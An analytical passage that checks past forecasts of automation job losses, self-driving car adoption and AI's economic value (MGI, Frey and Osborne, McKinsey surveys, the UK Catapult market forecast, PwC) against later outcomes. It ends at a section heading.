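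BCG's forecasts of what the robots would achieve are less impressive. It expected robots to perform about 25% of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10%, but no statistical office counts tasks, so official data can't check this. It also expected robots to raise output per worker by 10% to 30%, on top of gains from other improvements. US manufacturing output per hour was roughly the same in 2024 as in 2014, but this is not a fair test of a worldwide forecast, because more than half of the robots installed in 2024 went to China, where output per worker rose for many reasons besides robots. Still, BCG's record suggests that a forecaster can be right about adoption and wrong about the benefits, whereas MGI's Internet of Things estimates failed mainly because customers were slow to adopt the technology.

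In August 2015, Forrester predicted that automation would eliminate 22.7 million US jobs by 2025 and create 13.6 million, a net loss of 9.1 million. US payrolls instead grew from about 142 million to about 158 million by the end of 2025.

It is hard to believe that the US would have had 167 million jobs without automation, as Forrester could argue to defend its estimated net loss of nine million. About 81% of Americans aged 25 to 54 already had jobs at the end of 2025, up from about 77% in 2015. Another nine million jobs, spread evenly across age groups, would have raised that share to about 85%, and the US record is just under 82%. The gross figures are harder to judge, because no survey separates jobs that automation eliminated from jobs that ended for other reasons.

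### Half of all work by 2055

In January 2017, MGI's *A Future That Works* estimated that machines could do half of today's work activities by about 2055, but possibly as early as 2035 or as late as 2075. MGI divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, such as greeting customers or operating a forklift, and estimated when machines would take over each activity.

Machines could do half of all work activities without fully automating any job, if they did half of each worker's tasks. The McKinsey Global Institute said in a later briefing that existing technology could fully automate only about 5% of occupations, but could do about 30% of the activities in 60% of occupations.

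The World Economic Forum's *Nearly half of current jobs could be automated by 2055* (2017) made this substitution in its headline, although its text correctly referred to work. It said that politics and public sentiment could delay automation by as many as 20 years, but did not mention that MGI's range also extended 20 years in the other direction.

### How MGI reached 400 to 800 million

Later in 2017, McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* used the same four-step model to estimate how much work machines would have taken over in 46 countries by 2030 and how many workers this would displace.

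The McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) estimated the pace of automation in four steps. First, it listed 18 capabilities, such as recognising patterns, understanding language and handling objects, and estimated when machines would reach the level each activity required. An activity that needed several capabilities could be automated only once machines had all of them. Second, MGI allowed time for engineers to turn the capabilities into a working product. Third, it compared the cost of the product with local wages and assumed that employers would start buying once the machine cost no more than the worker. Fourth, it estimated how quickly adoption would spread. Past technologies had taken between about 8 and 28 years to spread through their markets, and MGI used the two ends of this range for its fast and slow scenarios.

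Suppose, as an invented example, that packing boxes requires vision and dexterity. Machines already see well enough, and experts expect them to become dexterous enough sometime between 2020 and 2035. Engineers then need two to eight years to build a product, and wages are high enough for employers to buy it at once. On the fast assumptions, the product reaches the market in 2022 and finishes spreading in 2030, when machines do all of the packing. On the slow assumptions, machines do none of the packing until the product arrives in 2043, and it finishes spreading in 2071.

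Low wages can delay automation further. If a machine costs $20 an hour and that cost falls by 5% a year, an employer who pays workers $20 an hour buys it immediately, but one who pays $5 waits 27 years. This is why MGI's middle scenario had machines doing 23% of current work in the United States by 2030 but only 9% in India.

MGI combined the fast assumptions into one scenario and the slow ones into another, with a third in the middle. The global results were as follows.

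| Adoption scenario | Share of work automated by 2030 | Workers displaced | Workers who must change occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | Almost zero | Almost none | Fewer than 10 million |
| Middle | 15% | About 400 million | 75 million |
| Fastest | Up to a third | About 800 million | 375 million |

The low figure in the headline, 400 million, is MGI's middle scenario. MGI's full range is from almost no displaced workers to 800 million.

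Leaving out the slow scenario raises the number a reader would take as the best guess. The midpoint of "400 to 800 million" is 600 million, 50% higher than MGI's own middle scenario, while the midpoint of the full range is about 400 million. The shorter range also suggests that large losses are certain and only their size is in doubt, although MGI's model included a scenario in which automation displaced almost no one by 2030.

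MGI attached no probability to either range, but if both are treated as 80% ranges, the interval score, where lower is better, shows how much leaving out the low end could matter. If the true number were 100 million, "400 to 800 million" would score 3,400 (its width of 400 plus ten times a miss of 300), and "zero to 800 million" would score 800. If the true number were 500 million, the shorter range would do better, scoring 400 against 800. Publishing the shorter range therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks the bottom half of the full range is unlikely, and MGI did not say how likely that half was.

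The full range, from almost zero to 800 million, would have been a less useful headline, but it would have shown readers that the model could predict very little about 2030. MGI was fairly sure that machines would eventually do much of today's work but very unsure when. Because 2030 comes before the earliest date at which MGI expected machines to do half of all work, small changes in timing change the estimate enormously.

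MGI also in effect assumed that every hour of automated work removes an hour of employment, since its middle scenario has machines taking over 15% of work activities and displacing 15% of the workforce. If machines took over 15% of the tasks of each of 100 workers, MGI would count 15 workers as displaced, though their employer might keep all 100 and give them other things to do.

### What MGI disclosed and what readers saw

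MGI disclosed the slow scenario in its executive summary, which gave the range as almost zero to one third, with a midpoint of 15%. It filed the summary as written testimony with a California state commission in January 2018. McKinsey also published an interactive chart of jobs gained and lost, with a note that the data "are not a prediction". The chart combined the middle scenario for automation with a "step-up" scenario for new jobs, in which governments and businesses deliberately create more of them. Someone looking up their own occupation would therefore have seen a middle estimate of job losses alongside an optimistic estimate of hiring.

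Most press coverage used the headline figures. *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs* (Meyer, 2017), in *Fortune*, reported that 400 million to 800 million of today's jobs "will be automated by 2030" and did not mention a slower scenario. It did quote Susan Lund, one of the report's authors, who expected enough jobs for everyone "in most scenarios". ImpactAlpha, a news site for investors, printed the full range but misunderstood it, telling readers that losses would run from almost zero to one third "depending on the country in question". The range reflected MGI's uncertainty about the pace of automation.

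Discover magazine reported all three scenarios, which shows that a journalist could find and explain them. But it gave the figure for the slowest scenario as 5% of jobs, perhaps confusing it with the 5% of occupations that machines could fully automate.

MGI's headline presented its middle estimate, about 400 million, as the minimum. MGI could defend this as a guide for planning, because a government that wants to know how much retraining it might have to pay for learns little from a scenario in which nobody needs any. But planning for a severe case doesn't require misstating the minimum. MGI could have kept its warning with wording such as "about 400 million, but anywhere from almost none to 800 million".

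### What happened to the high-risk occupations

The OECD's own test covers the most countries. In *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?*, Georgieff and Milanez (2021) followed employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Every country gained jobs. Within countries, employment grew by 6% in occupations at high risk of automation and 18% in those at low risk.

The ranking of occupations therefore had some predictive value, unlike Blinder's ranking of offshorable jobs, which Ozimek found had no relationship to job growth. But the high-risk occupations still grew. Even if automation caused the entire gap between 6% and 18% growth, these occupations ended the period with only about 10% fewer jobs than they would otherwise have had.

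Automation probably did not cause all of the slower job growth in high-risk occupations. The number of workers with little education, who were concentrated in those occupations, fell over the same years. Georgieff and Milanez found that these workers' employment rate did not drop relative to other groups, largely because their numbers fell in line with employers' demand for them. The shrinking supply of such workers could itself have slowed growth in the jobs they usually do.

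The ranking also failed to predict which countries would have weaker job growth. According to the OECD's policy brief on the study, *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, countries that faced a higher risk in 2012 had faster job growth afterwards.

In a different test in 2022, Michael Handel of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) looked at 27 occupations that four widely cited works on automation had used as examples of jobs under threat. Employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, very close to the 7.8% in the bureau's ten-year projections and slightly faster than the 6.6% growth in US employment as a whole.

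The match was close because two errors cancelled out. Ten of the occupations, such as fast-food workers and truck drivers, were exposed mainly to newer robots and AI, and grew by 13.9% rather than the projected 8.7%. The other 17, such as cashiers and travel reservation agents, had also been exposed to older technology like online shopping and office software, and grew by only 2.7% rather than the projected 7.1%. If the same was true in other countries, some of the OECD's gap between high-risk and low-risk jobs may reflect websites and self-service tills more than robots.

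Setting Frey and Osborne's probabilities beside the employment figures for some of these occupations shows how loosely the two were related.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | BLS projection, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | −11% | −51% |
| Loan officers | 98% | +10% | −4% |
| Cashiers | 97% | +4% | +3% |
| Paralegals | 94% | +26% | +14% |
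| Fast-food and counter workers | 92% or more | +14% | +30% |
| Retail salespersons | 92% | +8% | 0% |
| Freight and stock movers | 85% | −1% | +27% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 79% | +13% | +9% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | +18% | +32% |
| Computer programmers | 48% | −3% | −41% |
| Reporters and journalists | 11% | −6% | −28% |
| Lawyers | 4% | +13% | +9% |

Eight of these occupations were above Frey and Osborne's 70% cut-off. Employment fell in two of them and grew by more than a quarter in two others. Programmers and journalists had some of the steepest falls, though neither occupation was in the high-risk group. This is only a rough check, because half of the decade had passed before Frey and Osborne published. Changes in how statisticians classify occupations can also exaggerate some of the movements. The bureau's projections were also far off, though they were much more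 accurate for the group of 27 as a whole than for single occupations.

Handel also asked how often occupations shrink as fast as the 47% seemed to imply. An occupation that loses 25% of its jobs in each of two decades loses 44% in total. Of the 669 occupations Handel could follow from 1999 to 2018, about 15% shrank at least that fast, and they held only 9% of all jobs in 1999. Occupations that collapse tend to be small. Half of all US occupations have fewer than about 54,000 workers, so national employment would barely change even if one of them disappeared completely.

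This comparison describes the 47% as a forecast that the total number of jobs would fall. Frey and Osborne had made no such forecast, so Handel's evidence counts against the popular reading of their paper but does not test their actual claim, which was about what machines could do. The bureau also had a stake in the argument, because Frey and Osborne had criticised its projections for lagging behind technology. But the employment counts come from large surveys, and anyone can compare them with the predictions.

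Handel explains why exposure to automation often doesn't lead to job loss. A cheaper service can attract more customers. Automated financial advice, for example, reaches people who could never afford an adviser. Employers can also give workers new tasks when machines take over old ones. Job titles cover more kinds of work than outsiders expect. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving trucks included three million drivers, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and some of those drove cement mixers on local roads.

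### What remains open until 2030

These results do not show how current AI will affect jobs. Frey and Osborne assumed that creativity and social skills would protect a job, and gave writers and lawyers about a 4% probability of automation. Generative AI can draft articles and contracts, so their ranking is a poor guide to an occupation's exposure now. The ranking held from 2012 to 2019, but it could even reverse. In 2023, MGI brought its own dates forward, estimating that 30% of the hours worked in the US economy could be automated by 2030 (Confino, 2023, *Generative A.I. will upend the workforce, McKinsey says*).

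Industrial robots alone are unlikely to displace the 400 million workers in MGI's estimate. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in *Robots and Jobs* (2020) that each robot installed in the United States between 1990 and 2007 removed about 3.3 jobs nationally. If that held everywhere, the 4.7 million robots in operation in 2024 would account for about 15 million lost jobs. The International Federation of Robotics expected annual installations to rise from 542,000 in 2024 to about 700,000 in 2028, which would still leave the total far below 400 million. Most of the displacement would have to come from other machines and software, increasingly AI.

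Employment totals can neither confirm nor refute MGI's estimates. In January 2026 the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, expected 186 million people to be unemployed that year, or 4.9% of the world's labour force. That is far fewer than 400 million, but MGI counted workers displaced over 14 years and expected most of them to find other work. It predicted that rising incomes, care for older people and new construction would create enough jobs to replace those lost. Low unemployment in 2030 would therefore be consistent with all three scenarios.

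A count of displaced workers would be a better test, but no country keeps one that isolates automation. The US government surveys displaced workers every two years, and the main reasons it records for job loss are that the workplace closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished the position. A clerk replaced by software and a clerk who lost the job in a merger could both give the third reason.

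MGI's model can be checked more practically because it began with activities. Researchers could choose a few hundred of the 2,000 activities, visit a random sample of workplaces in 2030, and measure how much of the time people spent on those activities in 2016 had been taken over by machines. A share near 15% would match the middle scenario, and a share near zero would match the slowest. Researchers could then track the workers who had done those activities to find out how many had lost their jobs and how many had only changed what they did.

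## Forecasts of self-driving cars, 2012–2026

Several forecasts of self-driving cars have reached their target dates, and they are easier to check than forecasts of job losses because cars are easier to count than displaced workers. Consultancies began publishing these forecasts when Google's test cars were appearing on Californian roads. In a 2012 report based on interviews with technologists, car executives, academics and regulators, KPMG and the Center for Automotive Research warned that a complacent company could find itself "left behind, irrelevant".

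Whether a forecast came true often depends on what counts as self-driving. Engineers use a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver can look away but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi (driverless taxi), needs no driver within a defined area or set of conditions. Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which could drive anywhere a person can.

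### MGI's $0.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion

In *Disruptive technologies*, MGI estimated in 2013 that self-driving cars and trucks could be worth $0.2 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year by 2025. It assumed that 75% to 90% of high-end cars and 20% to 30% of mid-priced cars sold between 2017 and 2020 would be able to drive themselves. By 2025, 10% to 20% of the world's 1.2 billion cars, or 120 million to 240 million, would have this ability. MGI valued each hour saved for a driver at $2 to $8.

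A car that drives itself for an hour a day would therefore save its owner $730 to $2,920 a year. Multiplying by the number of cars gives $88 billion to $700 billion. The high end is eight times the low end, which is close to the spread of MGI's whole range. The rest of MGI's range had to come from other benefits, such as fewer crashes, lower fuel use and driverless trucks.

If self-driving means that the driver can stop watching the road, carmakers sold no self-driving cars between 2017 and 2020. Audi announced in 2017 that it had fitted a Level 3 system to its A8, but according to Just Auto, it then had to wait for laws that would let drivers use the system. Honda was arguably the first carmaker to get a Level 3 system certified, for its Legend saloon in Japan in 2021.

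Driverless cars were still rare in 2025. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, an article on the firm's latest survey of the industry, reports more than 700,000 driverless taxi rides a week, mostly in the United States and China. If each robotaxi gave 20 rides a day, about 5,000 cars would have been enough. MGI's low figure is 24,000 times that number. If each ride lasted 20 minutes and saved someone from driving, the time saved, valued at $8 an hour, was worth less than $100 million a year.

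MGI's premises look much more accurate if Level 2 counts. Carmakers sell roughly 80 million cars a year. If a quarter of those sold from 2018 to 2025 had Level 2 systems, about 160 million such cars were on the road by the end of 2025, well within MGI's range. The quarter is an assumption, but a plausible one, because many ordinary models now offer these systems.

| MGI's premise | If the car must drive unsupervised | If Level 2 counts |
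|---|---|---|
| 75–90% of high-end cars sold in 2017–20 | None | Many, often as an optional extra |
| 20–30% of mid-priced cars sold in 2017–20 | None | Some |
| 120–240 million cars by 2025 | Several thousand robotaxis and a few Level 3 cars | Perhaps 160 million |
| $2–8 for each hour saved | Less than $100 million a year in total | Almost no hours saved |

MGI's category, "autonomous and near-autonomous vehicles", could include Level 2 cars, and MGI could not have specified an SAE level since SAE did not publish its scale until 2014. But Level 2 saves drivers almost no time, because they have to watch the road and cannot read or work. So even if Level 2 cars count towards MGI's number of vehicles, they would not provide most of the value that MGI attached to them. Driver assistance has probably prevented some crashes, for example through automatic emergency braking, but cars can have that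 feature without steering themselves.

At least one critic thought MGI had been too cautious. Driverless Future's *McKinsey report on disruptive technologies fails to see full implications* argued in May 2013 that people would give up their own cars and share driverless ones, which could cut the number of cars by a factor of five to ten.

MGI also wrote that technology was probably not the biggest hurdle, and it worried more about regulation and public support. Audi's experience fits this view, and so does McKinsey's 2021 survey *What's next for autonomous vehicles?*, in which 60% of industry executives named regulation as the main bottleneck. But companies that develop self-driving cars have a reason to blame regulators before their own engineers. Arizona is a better test because it has allowed cars with nobody at the wheel since 2018. If regulation had been the main obstacle, driverless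 cars should have spread across the state within a few years. But in 2023 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, still offered rides in only part of the Phoenix area.

The executives' answers had also changed by 2025, when they ranked high costs first and regulation lower. Much of that cost comes from teaching the software to handle rare situations on the road and proving that it can, so technology was a bigger hurdle than MGI had thought.

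### Forecasts from other publishers

In 2016, McKinsey estimated that up to 15% of new cars sold in 2030 could be fully autonomous. That figure came from its "high-disruption" scenario, in which regulators removed obstacles, developers made the cars safe and customers were keen to pay for them. McKinsey's low scenario had almost no such cars. Transport Systems Catapult's *Market Forecast for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), a British study that used the low scenario, put their share at 0.2% in 2030. The high figure is 75 times that, but a reader who saw only "up to 15%" could not have known how much the estimate depended on the scenario.

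McKinsey later became more cautious. In McKinsey's January 2023 base case, 12% of vehicles produced in 2030 would be Level 3 or higher, according to Girling, a journalist at *Automotive World*. Although this central estimate also included less automated cars, it was lower than McKinsey's earlier maximum for fully autonomous cars. McKinsey advises carmakers and their suppliers, who might hire it whether they expected to lead the shift to self-driving cars or feared it.

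BCG, which has similar clients, used a method that was easier to follow. In 2015 it estimated how fast the equipment's price would fall and compared that price with what 1,500 American consumers said they would pay. It concluded that fully autonomous cars would make up about 3% of sales in 2030 and 10% in 2035.

In 2017 RethinkX, a think tank co-founded by the technology speaker Tony Seba, made the boldest forecast, that by 2030 fleets of self-driving electric cars would provide 95% of the miles Americans travel by car. It calculated that rides would cost far less per mile than owning a car, and assumed that once they did, people would switch as fast as they had adopted earlier technologies. RethinkX is a non-profit, but its reports also promote Seba's broader theory of sudden technological disruption.

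Waymo gave about half a million rides a week in November 2026. At six miles a ride, that is about 0.005% of the miles driven in the United States. To reach 95% by the end of 2030, robotaxi travel would have to double about every three and a half months for four years. RethinkX wrote that the change would come within ten years of regulators approving the cars. It expected approval around 2020, but a defender could argue that the ten years have hardly begun.

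In June 2017, Intel and the research firm Strategy Analytics estimated that a "passenger economy" of driverless transport services would be worth $800 billion in 2035 and $7 trillion a year by 2050, so their forecast cannot be even partly checked until 2035. Three months earlier, Intel had agreed to pay about $15 billion for Mobileye, which makes cameras and chips for self-driving systems. ARK Invest, a fund manager that has held large stakes in Tesla, predicted that autonomous taxis would add more than $2 trillion to US GDP by 2035, which is more than MGI's high figure for the whole world in 2025.

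IHS, now part of S&P Global, had less to gain from optimism because it sells forecasts to carmakers and their suppliers, who need accurate sales figures to plan their factories. In 2014 it expected carmakers to sell 11.8 million self-driving cars in 2035, and in 2016 it raised the figure to 21 million. By 2023 S&P Global Mobility expected fewer than 6% of the vehicles sold in 2035 to have any Level 4 functions, including automated parking. If carmakers sell about 100 million vehicles that year, that is under 6 million, less than a third of the 2016 figure.

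When S&P Global Mobility announced its 2023 forecast, it wrote that "more than a few consultancies" had been swept up in the excitement of the 2010s. It did not mention that IHS had nearly doubled its own estimate then. A wish to sell advice or shares cannot fully explain the errors if a company with a commercial reason to be accurate made the same mistake.

Todd Litman of the Victoria Transport Policy Institute in Canada was among the most cautious forecasters. He reasoned that self-driving would take decades to spread through the world's cars, as earlier features such as automatic transmissions and airbags had. Litman favours public transport and compact cities, so he too had a reason to prefer his forecast of slow adoption. Yet an early version of it had self-driving cars at 2% to 5% of sales in the 2020s, which was too high as of 2026.

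| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Fully autonomous share of new cars |
|---|---|---|
| Litman | About 2014 | 2–5% in the 2020s, 20–40% in the 2030s |
| BCG | 2015 | 3% in 2030, 10% in 2035 |
| McKinsey, low scenario | 2016 | 0.2% in 2030 |
| McKinsey, high scenario | 2016 | Up to 15% in 2030 |
| S&P Global Mobility | 2023 | Under 6% in 2035, including cars that only park themselves |

People in the industry could have found doubters. Greentech Media reported on a live poll at a conference held by the research firm BNEF, in which nearly three quarters of voters thought Americans would not be able to buy a Level 5 car before 2030. At the time, Level 4 cars were still expected around 2020, and carmakers' public statements implied that Level 5 cars would follow about five years later. A conference poll is weak evidence, but these voters were closer to the truth than most of the published reports.

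### How fast the dates slipped

McKinsey surveyed people in the industry in 2021, in the summer of 2023 and in January 2025. The surveys show how far expectations moved over that period. The 2021 survey covered 75 executives.

| Use | Expected in 2021 | Expected in 2023 | Expected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 motorway driving in private cars | 2024 or 2025 | – | – |
| Robotaxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 |
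| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2028–2031 | 2032 |
| Level 4 city driving in private cars | – | 2030 | 2032 |

The 2023 survey's forecast for robotaxis is uncertain because McKinsey has reported two different dates. McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, the article on that survey, gives the date for large-scale availability as "by 2030", while the article on the 2025 survey gives the 2023 forecast as 2029. If the 2023 forecast was 2030, the date did not slip between the two surveys.

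The average slip across all uses is a more complete measure. Dividing it by the number of years between surveys gives the number of years the forecasts slipped per year.

| Period | Years elapsed | Average slip in years | Years slipped per year elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to summer 2023 | About 2 | 2–3 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Summer 2023 to January 2025 | About 1.5 | 1–2 | 0.7–1.3 |
| Whole period | About 3.5 | 3–5 | 0.9–1.4 |

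If a forecast slips by one year every year, a rate of 1.0, the technology never gets closer. Forecasts put large-scale robotaxis at least five years away in 2021 and about five years away in January 2025. At a rate below 1.0, the technology does arrive, but much later than the latest forecast. The wait is the forecast time remaining divided by one minus the rate. If five years remain and the forecast slips by two thirds of a year per year, the wait is 15 years, so large-scale robotaxis would arrive in 2040 instead of 2030.

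That calculation depends on the slip rate, which is rough because McKinsey rounds its dates to whole years and different people answered each survey. Movemnt, a transport news site, reports that the 2025 survey covered 91 people, including 43 from the European Union and 13 from Asia. In the 2021 survey, start-ups gave earlier dates than established companies. A survey with more Europeans or fewer start-ups could therefore show a delay even if nobody had changed their mind.

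In 2021, the executives expected private cars capable of Level 4 motorway driving by 2024 or 2025, but by the end of 2025 no carmaker was selling one. The share of those surveyed who expected the mass market to move to Level 3 or higher fell from 52% in 2023 to 39% in 2025. In the 2025 survey, 49% thought the market would still centre on advanced versions of Level 2 in 2035.

Cost estimates rose as the forecast dates moved later. In 2023, the executives' estimates of the investment needed before launch were 30% to 100% higher than in 2021, depending on the use. By 2025, the estimates for trucks had risen another 50% to 60%.

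McKinsey's consultants see signs that the delays are ending, at least for trucks in North America. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they think development is faster and commercial launches are closer than a few years ago, and concludes that truck timelines no longer seem to slip by two or three years at a time. The average slip has also shrunk, which fits this conclusion. But the expected date for trucks still slipped by a year in the 2025 survey, and McKinsey's next survey would have to show little or no slip to confirm the change.

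### Britain's £42 billion market

British ministers used a forecast of self-driving vehicles to argue for a new law. The forecast came from the Catapults, innovation centres that the government helps to fund. A government unit, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, commissioned the first edition from the Transport Systems Catapult and two consultancies, Element Energy and Cambridge Econometrics. The Transport Systems Catapult said the unit needed the figures "to build a business case for UK government support", including for projects the unit itself was sponsoring.

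The 2017 edition multiplied the number of vehicles at Level 3 or above by their price. It took its central scenario for worldwide adoption from BCG, its low one from McKinsey, and its high one from McKinsey and the bank Goldman Sachs. It then assumed that Europe, including Britain, would adopt the vehicles faster than the rest of the world.

A second edition, Connected Places Catapult's *Market Forecast For Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, followed in 2020. This time the government unit supplied the scenarios for British adoption, and the Catapult and Element Energy checked them. The central and high estimates for 2025 fell sharply, but the central estimates for 2035 rose.

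| Estimate for the UK | 2017 edition | 2020 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and vans sold in 2025, low | 7,000 | 19,000 |
| Cars and vans sold in 2025, central | 790,000 | 44,000 |
| Cars and vans sold in 2025, high | 1,510,000 | 220,000 |
| All vehicles sold in 2035, central | 1.16 million | 1.36 million |
| Market in 2035, central (2019 prices) | £29.3 billion | £41.7 billion |

By the end of 2025, Britain had not approved any car model as self-driving, so even the low figures were too high. The 2017 range was so wide that its low figure was only 7,000 vehicles too high, although its central figure was 790,000 too high. The 2020 range has the better interval score at 80% coverage, about 0.4 million compared with 1.6 million for the 2017 range.

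Like McKinsey in its 2021 review of the Internet of Things, the Catapult found slower adoption than it had expected but stayed optimistic about later years. It cut its central estimate for 2025 by 94% but raised its estimate for 2035, so sales would have to grow about thirtyfold in ten years. Part of the increase in market value came from higher prices, because the 2020 edition assumed that self-driving equipment would stay expensive for longer and that more of the vehicles would be electric.

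The £41.7 billion is also mostly the price of the vehicles themselves, most of which people would have bought anyway. Only £6.4 billion of it is for self-driving technology. The Catapult estimated that making the technology would add £2.7 billion to the British economy in 2035, about 6% of the headline figure. It also estimated 38,000 additional jobs, including 14,600 at suppliers. KPMG (2016) had forecast more than 300,000 jobs, but it counted benefits to the wider economy that the Catapult left out.

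Forecasts for the British market in 2035 ranged from £16.2 billion to £82.4 billion. The central figure assumed that Britain would be the "epicentre" of the technology. When the Connected Places Catapult tested a case in which North America pulled ahead after 2025, the forecast for Britain fell to £17.8 billion. Waymo and its American rivals have since made that case look more realistic. The Bank of England and the Office for National Statistics reviewed the economic method, but their review did not make the adoption scenarios more certain.

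Ministers dropped the range as soon as they began to use the forecast. In January 2021, the transport minister Rachel Maclean announced that the market could be worth £41.7 billion by 2035. The forecast's 2020 edition still used Goldman Sachs's 2015 work to estimate how far other regions would lag behind Britain, but Transform Industry, a trade publication, told readers that the £41.7 billion figure did not come from "commercial analyst predictions" and could be seen as an official government estimate.

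In a 2022 policy paper, the UK government presented the central estimate as a maximum, writing that the market could be worth "as much as £42 billion". techUK, which represents technology companies, repeated the £41.7 billion figure in written evidence to Parliament. The government's impact assessment for the Automated Vehicles Bill warned that without a new law "we risk preventing a nascent, £42 billion industry" from developing. That sentence omitted the forecast year, 2035, and presented forecast sales as the size of an existing industry.

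The car industry lobbied for the Automated Vehicles Bill with its own estimates. Moran (2024), in *Automated Vehicles Bill will unlock multi-billion UK self-driving revolution*, reported a trade body's estimate that self-driving technology could save 3,200 lives by 2040. After the bill became law in May 2024, the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles announced faster pilots of driverless services under a headline that included "38,000 jobs on the horizon".

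The forecast probably did not decide the matter. British law did not make clear who was responsible when a car drove itself, and the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had spent more than three years on the question before recommending a new act. The law would have needed clarifying even if the market had been worth £4 billion. The forecast may have mattered more for public spending. According to the Catapult, the 2017 edition "helped to justify investment in the sector", and by 2022 the government unit had helped secure over £400 million from government and industry. To judge that spending, ministers needed an estimate of how much of the market depended on it, which neither edition gave.

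### Right direction, wrong timing

Defenders of the early forecasts can point to Waymo, whose cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to a November 2026 report in *Fortune*. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On this view, the forecasters correctly predicted that cars would drive themselves more safely than people do, and were wrong only about when.

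The safety figures are Waymo's own, but they cover enough miles to be meaningful for injuries. They are less informative about deaths, because American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal accidents per 100 million miles and would have had only about three over the same distance, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo's cars also still have trouble with situations that police officers and road crews create. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, but paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

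The forecasters were only partly right about how self-driving cars would develop. MGI expected people to buy cars that drove themselves, starting with expensive models. Instead, self-driving taxis arrived in selected cities, closer to the shared cars that Driverless Future had described in 2013. Driverless Future was also only partly right, because those taxis have not yet reduced the number of cars people own. Private cars have mostly stopped at Level 2, and industry experts now expect them to stay near that level until at least 2035.

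The forecasts were useful mainly for their estimates of timing. Engineers had been demonstrating self-driving cars for decades, so most people already knew that such cars might exist one day. Investors, carmakers and transport ministries needed to know whether to act in 2015 or in 2030. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a benefit that arrives ten years late is worth about half as much. Argo AI, a start-up backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in 2022 because its backers no longer wanted to wait.

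Almost all the dated predictions that have come due were too early, including Litman's, and most publishers who revised their dates moved them back. If the forecasters had only been unsure of the timing, some would have been too early and others too late. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also concludes that predictions of deployment "have tended to be overly optimistic". A reader in 2016 could have corrected for this pattern by adding several years to any published date.

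The same correction could be wrong now because AI has improved quickly since the last McKinsey survey, and a company that already runs driverless taxis in several cities has less left to demonstrate than one with a few test cars. The World Economic Forum expects large numbers of robotaxis in 40 to 80 cities by 2035, mostly in China and the United States. Readers can check this forecast by counting cities, but only after someone defines how many robotaxis count as a large number.

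## Estimates of AI's effect on output and jobs, 2017–2026

Estimates of AI's total effect on output and employment involve much larger sums than estimates for self-driving cars alone, and they are harder to check. The most quoted come from three firms. In 2017 the accounting and consulting firm PwC valued AI at $15.7 trillion in 2030. In 2023 McKinsey valued generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. The bank Goldman Sachs wrote that year that generative AI could raise world output by 7% and expose 300 million jobs to automation.

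### PwC's $15.7 trillion

PwC announced its figure in *Sizing the Prize* in June 2017 and explained its method in a technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018).

Nobody had data on AI use, so PwC first measured how productivity had changed with the amount of software, databases, computers and machinery per worker between 1997 and 2015. A 1% increase in that amount per worker was associated with 0.51% higher productivity in the United States, 0.94% in China and about 0.2% in Europe. PwC's main assumption was that future AI would affect productivity as this older technology had.

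PwC used these results even where they were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and replaced negative ones with zero. Replacing negative results pushes the total up. If the true effect in two industries is zero and random error produces estimates of −0.05 and +0.05, the average is zero, but replacing the negative estimate with zero raises the average to 0.025.

PwC's experts and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, then scored nearly 300 uses of AI for how far they would improve products, tailor them to customers or save time. PwC fed both sets of results into a model of the world economy. In the model's projection for 2030, $6.6 trillion of the gain came from higher productivity and $9.1 trillion from better products. Most of the $9.1 trillion depended on new firms entering the market and forcing prices down. PwC acknowledged that this might not happen if a few companies kept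 the data to themselves.

In PwC's model, world GDP in 2030 is $114 trillion without further AI and up to 14% higher with it, which is the widely cited gain of $15.7 trillion. PwC also ran three tests, all of which produced smaller gains. Slower adoption reduced the gain to $11.2 trillion, later adoption to $14.2 trillion and a lower value for product quality to $15.2 trillion. None of the tests varied the link between technology and productivity, although PwC's estimates of that link differed almost fivefold between Europe and China.

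The technical report also cites a Facebook-funded study that estimated AI's benefit at an average of $149 billion to $295 billion a year over ten years, less than a fiftieth of PwC's figure for 2030. The studies cover different years and effects, but a gap this large suggests that $11.2 trillion was far from a worst case.

PwC described its results as the potential "size of the economic prize" and warned that wars, recessions or trade policy could cancel them out. Yet one of its tables stated that GDP "will be 14% higher in 2030 as a result of AI". The World Economic Forum's article on the launch also dropped the qualifications in its headline, *The global economy will be $16 trillion bigger by 2030* (Chainey, 2017). PwC wrote that *Sizing the Prize* made a "compelling case for AI investment" and that it was using the findings to help clients.

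PwC's later report, *Value in Motion*, gives a wider range of estimates. According to Our Today, a Jamaican news site, PwC estimated that AI could add up to 15 percentage points to world output over a decade, and much less if people and institutions trusted it less. The gains in its other two scenarios were 8 points and about 1 point. The highest figure had hardly changed since 2017.

### McKinsey's $2.6–4.4 trillion and its earlier automation date

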